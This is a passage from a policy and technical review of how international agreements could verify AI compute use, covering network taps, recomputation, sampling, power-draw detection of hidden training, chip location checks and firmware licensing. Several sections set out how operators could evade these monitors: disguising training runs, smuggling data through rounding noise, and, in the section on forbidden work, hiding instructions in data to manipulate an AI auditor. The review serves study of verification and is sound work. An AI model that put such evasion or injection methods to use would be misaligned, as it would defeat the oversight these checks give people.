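None of this directly reveals what the chips did, but a hidden computation is of little use if its results cannot leave. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to measure how much information could have left. The verifier calculates how well a permitted computation predicts each output, and the unpredicted part is the most information the owner could have smuggled out.

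### Guards and cameras

A gateway can't monitor traffic that bypasses it through another cable, so these designs still need people and cameras on site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, divides this work into continuous monitoring and random inspections. Cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. Other sensors detect suspicious radio signals or sounds and transmit only an alarm. At random intervals, inspectors examine the splitters, the seals and the origin of each monitoring device, and can take optical parts to a laboratory. The owner may insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who also watch one another.

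The inspectors do not have to take the AI chips apart, which makes this much less work than any scheme that relies on the chips being trustworthy. They also do not have to stop every leak. Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, although a short answer to a question could leak out in seconds.

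A state will find these visits easier to accept if the building contains only AI equipment. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to place AI chips next to advanced military hardware, because mixing them now would make later inspections harder.

### One request, from declaration to verdict

Cankaya traces a single request through the system. Suppose a company declares several hundred chips and reports that they run only an approved chatbot. A user asks the chatbot to translate a letter.

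The letter enters and the translation leaves through the tapped cable. The tap hashes all the traffic as one stream, without separating this request from file transfers and other users' requests. The company and the verifier both store the hashes with the time they received them. The company also keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what the traffic was. In one entry, the company might claim that a certain series of hashes covers the chatbot's answer to this request.

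Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick those hashes. The company must feed the original data, the manifest entry and the technical details of the computation into a group of at least three isolated machines in its own data centre, including one that the company trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each machine checks that the data match the stored hashes. It then reruns the declared model on the letter and checks that the same translation comes out, a step called *recomputation*. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the rules forbid the use. The machines compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If every check passes, the verifier learns little more than that the chosen hashes passed.

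Rerunning a large model requires powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Each side therefore pairs the chips with a small, simple device that gives them the letter but not the recorded translation, then compares their translation with the recorded one. A compromised chip could not fake a match because it would not have the recorded translation to copy.

The company fails the check outright if it cannot produce data that match the hashes. If the recomputation gives a different translation, either the company lied about the work or there was a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the machines disagree, and in that case nothing leaves the room. Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations open because they are partly political. This is a serious gap, since a state caught cheating will blame a software fault. Baker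 and colleagues suggest steps that start with a request for clarification and may go as far as a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can recompute only a tiny fraction of the work, but random sampling makes a tiny fraction go a long way. Suppose that a share f of all segments in the record is false. A random check lands on a true segment with probability 1 − f, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

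1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of detection, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the verifier needs 299 checks.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the record. The same number, 299, is enough for a million segments or for the 17 billion requests a day that Cankaya assumes for a fleet of 200,000 chips.

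Random checks suit rules about training, because a forbidden training run takes up a lot of chip time. A run using 1,000 chips, or one per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, would need about 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the owner had to file a checkable claim for every slice of chip time, about ten random checks a day over those 29 days would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the run.

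Sampling is much weaker against rare misuse. Suppose somebody sends 1,000 forbidden requests, perhaps for help with a weapon, among the day's 17 billion. The verifier would need to check about 51 million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a forbidden one. Even an audit that limits violations to 0.01 per cent of requests would still allow up to 1.7 million of them every day.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

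- **The choice is random.** An owner who could predict the checks would need to be honest only about the segments that the verifier was going to choose.
- **The owner fixes the segments in advance.** This is what the hashes are for. An owner who could write the record after hearing the verifier's choice would have to invent only a few hundred plausible segments.
- **The checks are reliable.** If a check recognises a false segment only half the time, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. Errors in the other direction also matter. If one honest segment in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, an audit of 300 checks on a completely honest owner has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

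The formula also gives every segment equal weight regardless of size, so an owner could benefit from putting forbidden work into a few large segments. Making each segment represent the same amount of computing would avoid this.

### Six layers of verification

Recomputation depends on a lot of equipment working as intended, and Baker and colleagues would not rely on it alone. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

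| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Several technical problems are unsolved |
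| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | A state may be unable to prove its findings to others |

Layers of verification miss far fewer violations in combination when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 30 per cent of violations, only 9 per cent will get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 30 per cent still will if the same trick defeats both.

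Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which may overstate their independence. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they collect, so a weakness in the cluster would affect both. The three layers that depend on people could all fail if a government confined a violation to a small, loyal group. Still, a state that wanted to cheat would have to deceive foreign engineers and silence its own staff at the same time, which take different skills.

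Checking declared work and searching for undeclared work or hidden chips are separate tasks. A rational cheater will attack the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that check. Adding more layers of checks on declared work, or even recomputing it perfectly, would not make up for a poor search for hidden clusters.

The layers also differ in how soon states could use them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

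### A data centre that neither side controls

Recomputation requires a site that can run the verifier's tests on the owner's secret data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. The owner's data centre produces hashes of its work, and the owner later sends the encrypted data to the neutral site. The verifier supplies its tests, which it may keep secret so that the owner cannot prepare for them. The computers at the site check that the data match the hashes, run the tests and report whether the work complied, without revealing either side's material to the other.

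The hashes could come from confidential-computing features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the other would still work if one had a flaw.

Cankaya would instead put the checking machines in every monitored data centre, so that extremely valuable data would not have to leave the owner's premises for a neutral site. But states would then have dozens of places to guard instead of one, each with the verifier's equipment handling the owner's secrets. Each side would need to trust only its own machine, whereas with a neutral site both would have to satisfy themselves that the site's hardware is sound.

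Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, while new mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. They estimate that the whole system would take a few years, depending on political will. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work. They list the cost, difficulty and duration of a large-scale rollout of network devices as unanswered questions.

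### When a computation does not repeat exactly

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. AI chips split each sum among many small processors, and the order may depend on how many users' requests the chip handles at once. A tiny difference can change a word in a chatbot's answer. In training, the differences build up from step to step.

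The verifier could tolerate small deviations, but then an owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way, compared with about 17 bits without any check. But a fleet of 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, which could carry 40 megabits of hidden information per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the fleet runs at full capacity and the owner controls every output.

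The better reply is to make the computation exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya, the owner has to record the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while a model is running. The verifier could then repeat the calculation on the same type of hardware. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* concedes that using a state's own technology to catch its lies seems risky. The alternative is to imitate the chip's rounding in software on a machine the verifier trusts. Cankaya has done this for a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with a program not yet optimised for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published software for repeatable results in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. The difficulty looks more like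 an engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle.

### Secrecy and cost

The checking machines handle model weights, training data and customers' messages, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. The verifier sends its questions in over one-way links. The owner receives each outgoing signal and resends it with its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. The one remaining leak is that the verifier's machine can signal one bit each time it fails on purpose, so Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults.

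*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a result follows from certain data without revealing the data, might one day replace these machines. They are slow to produce. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. This speed is still useful if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, or 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take ten times as many chips. Researchers have not yet worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

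Cost seems a smaller obstacle, at least for running models. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site. The whole system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures come from the system's designer, and no one has tested them in a working data centre. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data. The verifier must either treat the training cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster cables inside it.

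### Work that never appears in the record

Sampling can test only the segments that the owner has declared. An owner might report that a thousand chips were idle and use them to train a model that never leaves the building. The training would produce no traffic for the gateway to check until somebody used the model, and even then a research team inside the building might need to send out only brief conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the main danger remaining with their gateway is very small leaks combined with hidden work inside the data centre.

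The replies all involve some form of accounting. A verifier who knows how much computing a cluster can do can check whether the declared work uses up most of it, as it should. Power meters could provide an independent measure of the total. Cankaya also describes memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had used the space for something else would answer late or wrongly. The method interrupts normal work for tens of minutes when testing a group's fast memory and for hours when testing its storage drives. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has run initial tests of it. Taps on the cables between chips would also help, since a large training run has to use those cables, but these are the expensive taps.

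### Work that is honestly declared but may be forbidden

Even if every declaration is true, the verifier still has to decide whether the work was allowed. How hard this is depends almost entirely on the rule. A program can easily check whether a model is on an approved list or whether a training run stayed below a compute limit, but it is much harder to tell whether a conversation about viruses was medical research or preparation for an attack.

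Humans could not screen millions of segments a day alone, and the owner would not want them to read the data. Cankaya therefore expects AI systems to act as inspectors. In one proposal, an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can reveal. The owner might hide instructions in the data to manipulate such an auditor. Stored records offer some protection, because the verifier can re-examine them years later with better software, and a cheater would have to anticipate what that software will detect.

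Baker and colleagues point out that a model may pass a required test and still be dangerous, so better inspectors cannot fix a badly chosen rule. States might do well to start with rules where a program can determine compliance, because those produce fewer disputes.

### What engineers have built

Many of the parts exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp traffic on its network. Researchers at Rice University turned a network switch into a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at high speed. But Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has made. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much, though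 commercial equipment already handles such speeds.

The complete gateway, the group of mutually distrustful checking machines and the neutral data centre have been designed but not built, so any evidence of how well they would resist professional hackers is theoretical. The *Fides* paper, which presents an open-source software test version of a hashing tap, reports that Amodo Design divided the taps-and-recomputation approach into 17 pieces of work and rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

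Cankaya and colleagues think that one server running a model, one gateway and one verification server would be enough for a first demonstration, and that a small team of engineers could develop the gateway in a few months. Such a demonstration would not need a treaty or a large budget.

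## What do power use and other physical measurements reveal about a computation?

A probe on a power cable can usually show whether a chip is training a model, running one for users or doing something else. It is much worse at showing how much computation the chip has done. All the evidence so far comes from single chips, groups of up to eight chips and simulations, so nobody knows how well such sensors would work in a full data centre.

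### Why rivals might accept an outside sensor

A working chip draws current, heats up and gives off electromagnetic waves. Engineers call such physical traces *side channels*. A verifier can measure them with its own equipment, without access to the code, the data or the model's weights. It also doesn't have to trust the chip, which a rival controls and may have designed. Baker and colleagues add that states could fit separate sensors to existing chips and design them for security alone, whereas chip makers have to trade security against speed.

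The owner of the chips also has concerns, since a sensor could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, scan every device, take a random sample apart and keep the devices off the internet. Even a sensor with no hidden functions may record too much. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. A slow meter at the entrance to a building would presumably reveal less than a fast probe on one chip, so the two sides would need to agree on the sensor's position and sampling rate.

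### How training differs from other work

Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update many thousands of times. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update easiest to recognise. Power draw dips briefly during the update, probably because its speed depends more on the chip's memory than on the chip's calculating units.

When many chips train one model, they have to exchange results after each step. The group's total power draw drops by around 30 per cent during each exchange and then rises again, in a cycle that repeats about once a second, according to the published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

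A chip that serves users never runs a backward pass or an update. It processes a prompt in a short, intense burst of calculation, then generates the answer token by token, which takes less power. Requests from different users start and finish at different times, so total power use shows no steady rhythm. Work unrelated to AI varies more. Scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining can load a chip heavily, and a program that repeats about once a second can look like training.

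### Readings from the chip itself

The easiest source of data is the chip's own *telemetry*, the readings it reports about its condition. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were AI models in use and 185 were other work or idling. They classified the runs with a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, in this case 400.

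The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of the 30-second stretches in runs left out of its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the stretches that contained no training. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time on undisguised work from a chip model missing from its training data.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training runs, retrained the classifier on them and looked for new ones, until they had 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every disguise of a kind it had been trained on. When they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family alone, average accuracy was 92.2 per cent. For disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings, it was between 43 and 87 per cent. A treaty verifier should plan for these lower figures, because a state with an intelligence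 service might well obtain the classifier.

Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran on several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the largest group in the experiment had only eight.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software around the chip could falsify them, and improving the classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their conclusions hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering.

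### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the supply cables of an H200, a more recent Nvidia chip than the H100. The probe took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They recorded each model, which had from 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, in use and in three kinds of training.

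A random forest distinguished AI training, AI models in use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have given 55 per cent. The probe's extreme speed mattered little, since accuracy was still 95 per cent when the rate was reduced to about 38,000 readings a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings, in which they disguised training in four ways. They tested each disguise on a detector that had seen only the other three disguises in its training data. The detector still caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth leaves only a very short trace of the update, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they wrote the rule to catch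 this particular disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent in the four models for which they report the slowdown.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A detector of this kind needs examples of cheating, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that does not need them. The verifier records the current that a chip draws during its declared work and later flags any current that departs from those recordings.

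Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small model of 168 million parameters. His program learned only from recordings of this work, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, across five types of disguise.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive stretches. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was in use for only half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of about six per hour of real use.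 Kimpson also didn't adapt his disguises to the monitor or include the one that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

The experiment gives another reason to treat the 97 per cent figure with caution. When Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on his own recordings, one classified all of the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised training runs. A detector that works on one set of workloads may fail on another, even when both sets run on the same type of chip.

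The weak point of Kimpson's method is the quality of the recordings. When he left idling and prompt reading out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor would be useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. In another test, a different gap in the recordings caused the monitor to miss all 188 episodes without raising a single alarm on declared work. Including some training in the recordings had a similar effect, so inspectors would have to make sure that the operator trains nothing while they record. They would also have to record on several days, because a short recording from one day caused the monitor to flag 29 per cent of honest text generation from other days. They would need to test the monitor regularly by running training themselves, including runs that closely resemble the permitted work.

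### A meter for a whole building

Attaching a probe to each of 100,000 chips would take a lot of work, so a verifier would probably prefer a few meters on the cables that enter a building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this case. Their method tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, for example when one chip overheats and delays the rest. It divides the meter's record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the path of frequencies through the frames that stands out most from the background, penalizing each jump in frequency. Engineers developed this technique for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

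In the simulation, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It raised a false alarm in one per cent of five-minute periods without a large training run. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight disguises. Only one hid a large share of the training, up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per day-long run. Training a very small model with the disguise took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, which a state with plenty of spare chips might accept.

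The method may work less well in a real data centre than on simulated data. The model of training rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the model of ordinary use themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw to protect the electricity grid could also erase the rhythm, so the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips. Many agreements would permit small training runs, but a meter would detect those too and could not measure how large a run was.

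### How much hidden work a trusted meter could miss

The size of a run matters because most proposed agreements limit the amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes *power accounting*, which compares the power that a known number of chips should draw with the power they actually draw. This method works well for detecting crude lies. An A100 draws between 63 and 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when training at full load. If an owner claimed that a thousand A100s had been idle, the meter should show less than 100 kilowatts, so a reading of 370 kilowatts would show that the claim was false.

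Energy use is hard to convert into a precise amount of computation because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100 GPU, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two.

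Suppose that a declared job could honestly use anywhere between 100 and 200 units of energy. The verifier then has to accept a reading of 200. If the job really used only 100, the remaining 100 units could have powered hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues turn this into a general limit:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about the energy of cooling, idling and other overhead) ÷ lowest possible energy per hidden operation

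The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free on the chip, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

For the A100, the upper limit on hidden work is 116 per cent of capacity, where capacity is the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip handles some other formats faster. The limit is cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, and there may be no real program that could reach it. But in an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues fitted hidden work equal to 41 per cent of capacity into a run that used the same total energy as an honest one. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41 and 116 per cent.

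The calculation assumes an exact meter that nobody can falsify, and it assumes that the declared work really ran in the declared format. Confirming that requires something like recomputation. With more information, the verifier can lower the limit:

| What the verifier knows (each row adds to the rows above) | Hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
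| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under known conditions | 34% |
| Any hidden work resembles the AI computations in the experiment | 7.1% |
| The chip was active the whole time | 5.9% |

The limits in the lower rows are hard to achieve. To reach the 34 per cent limit, the verifier must know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method ready for use can provide it. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 100 per cent. The 7.1 per cent limit depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, and an inspector cannot check that assumption.

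The numbers could also be worse in other settings. They come from one chip model, and Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which a real verifier could not trust. The researchers could not vary the clock speed, which may widen the range of energy use, and they have no version of their limit for many chips together. If the 5.9 per cent figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the meter could miss as much work as 5,900 of them can do, enough to exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week.

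The timing of the power draw contains more information than the total energy discussed so far, which is why the same researchers could detect the rhythm of training in their other study. A power meter is therefore more useful for a rule that bans training at a site than for one that limits how much training happens there.

### Why a low false-alarm rate still produces many alarms

Imagine a site with 10,000 chips, all of which run only permitted work. A verifier checks each chip once a day with a detector that has Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. The expected number of false alarms is

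10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 per day

If ten of the chips are secretly training a model and the detector catches all ten, the verifier receives about 316 alarms, of which 97 per cent are false. Cheating is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because it gives every chip more chances to trigger a false alarm. Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would amount to about 27,000 a day across the site. One alarm is far too little data for a reliable rate, but it suggests that a detector would have to be much better. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per chip per day, the verifier would have to deal with ten a day.

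Looking for groups of alarms would help, because a hidden training run on 1,000 chips could add as many as 1,000 simultaneous alarms to the usual 306. But this works only if false alarms occur independently of one another. A software update that changed the power draw of every chip at once could look like an enormous training run.

### What an alarm should lead to

Kimpson compares an alarm to an *anomaly* in IAEA nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself mean that a state has broken the rules. The verifier could first check for harmless causes. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a list of known signals for each site, because some chips produce a regular rhythm themselves, as the A100's power management system does. If nothing on the list fits, the verifier could ask the owner which declared job was running and choose that part of the record for recomputation.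 If no declared job explains the signal, an on-site inspection would make sense.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that sensors can justify a closer check but cannot prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor flagged every part of a training run that threw away all its updates and so produced no trained model. It also signalled an alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. A government that accused a rival on this basis could easily be wrong, and the rival could offer an innocent explanation that nobody could disprove from the power record. The absence of alarms also proves little, because a monitor with faulty recordings can miss everything.

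These errors matter less if the alarm leads only to another check. Each false alarm then requires one recomputation, and 306 a day is close to the 299 random checks that would expose a record in which one per cent of segments are false. When the sensor misses a disguised violation, random recomputation and network taps may still find it. The sensor can also reveal training on supposedly idle chips, which those methods may miss.

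Before states could write alarm levels into an agreement, someone would have to measure a large group of chips through an outside meter, ideally for months and while a team tries to defeat the meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips this way but do not yet have the hardware.

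## Could both sides trust controls built into the chips?

Both sides probably couldn't trust controls built into the chips yet. An AI chip can already sign a statement about its location or software, but a verifier who distrusts the chip's designer has little reason to believe the statement, and American companies design most AI chips. Trustworthy built-in controls would be valuable because they would replace many of the probes, taps and reruns that outside checks require, and some designs could also stop a forbidden computation before it finished.

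### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

In *location attestation*, a chip provides evidence of where it is. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The location check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
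3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If a chip's reply to a server's message arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer than the signal's speed allows. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,500 km.

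A circle of that size can cover several countries. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul, so if a server in Seoul received a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip could be in either city. A reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 150 km, even if the signal travelled by radio, which rules out China. Verifiers therefore need servers near where they expect the chips to be.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study by Brass and Aarne, concludes that software on chips could verify their location in the near future. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes already exist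 on H100s.

Three researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with inspections, video checks, GPS and other options. One of them, Tavenner (2026), explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only signal timing and physical inspection met all their criteria, which included security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement because signal timing has serious limitations.

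The check locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used. Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A missing reply proves little, since the chip may be switched off. For a treaty, location checks could show that registered chips had not moved far, but inspectors with cameras could show this more precisely.

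### Protected execution

*Protected execution* isolates a program and its data from the rest of a computer, including software that the computer's owner controls. On an H100, it relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware for a valid signature. It then produces a signed report on its state, and a protected environment on the computer's main processor verifies that report.

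A developer could use such reports to show a foreign government that it had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on a forbidden dataset, without handing over the model. Two governments could also agree on a test program and let only that program run. The report identifies the software, but experts still have to verify that it does what the agreement requires.

Frontier training is harder to cover because it uses so many chips. Ansari wrote in April 2026, citing a 2025 report, that protected execution on AI chips did not yet support work across several chips. That seems out of date, since Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 chips and the links between them. But a training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks, and the developer would have to combine the reports from all the racks into one claim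 that a verifier could check.

Security against a state is also doubtful. Researchers repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's earlier version of the technology for ordinary processors. Ansari notes that chip makers designed these features for shared cloud computers and generally don't account for sophisticated physical attacks. A state that owns the chips can spend years attacking them in its own laboratories.

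### Licences that a chip needs to keep working

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. A licence is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then does the following:

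1. It looks for a licence in its memory and checks the regulator's signature.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. It records the licence number, which prevents the owner from using the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

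Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last about a week.

The regulator can in effect shut off the chip remotely by not issuing more licences, without sending it a command. The chip can still use up its current allowance and any other licences the owner may have saved. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence of use before they issue more licences.

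Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie estimates that engineers could develop a first version in three months and a more robust one in six, then install it on chips already sold through a firmware update. These are rough guesses, made without the chips' unpublished design details. The firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, although an attacker might struggle to repeat them reliably on thousands of chips. The theft of a regulator's key would be worse, because the thief could write valid licences for every chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce this risk.

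Petrie has since designed a version built into the chip itself. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential piece of the circuitry and halt it when the allowance ran out. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once each block also needs defences against physical attack.

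### Limits on links between chips

Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

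Much depends on the exact limit, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, a group of 128 sends out about half a megabyte of text per second. To train a 100-billion-parameter model jointly with other groups, the group would have to send about 200 gigabytes at each exchange, assuming two bytes per parameter. At half a megabyte a second, one exchange would take more than four days.

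Ansari describes a looser proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comment and would allow transfers of almost 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, an exchange would take 200 seconds, far too long for ordinary training, where chips exchange data about once a second. But INTELLECT-1 was trained on chips at distant sites that synchronised only every 38 minutes. If the same method worked for larger models, a 200-second exchange would take up less than a tenth of the training time.

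A group of chips can also train a model by itself. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Link limits therefore suit agreements that set higher thresholds or keep groups much smaller than 128 chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

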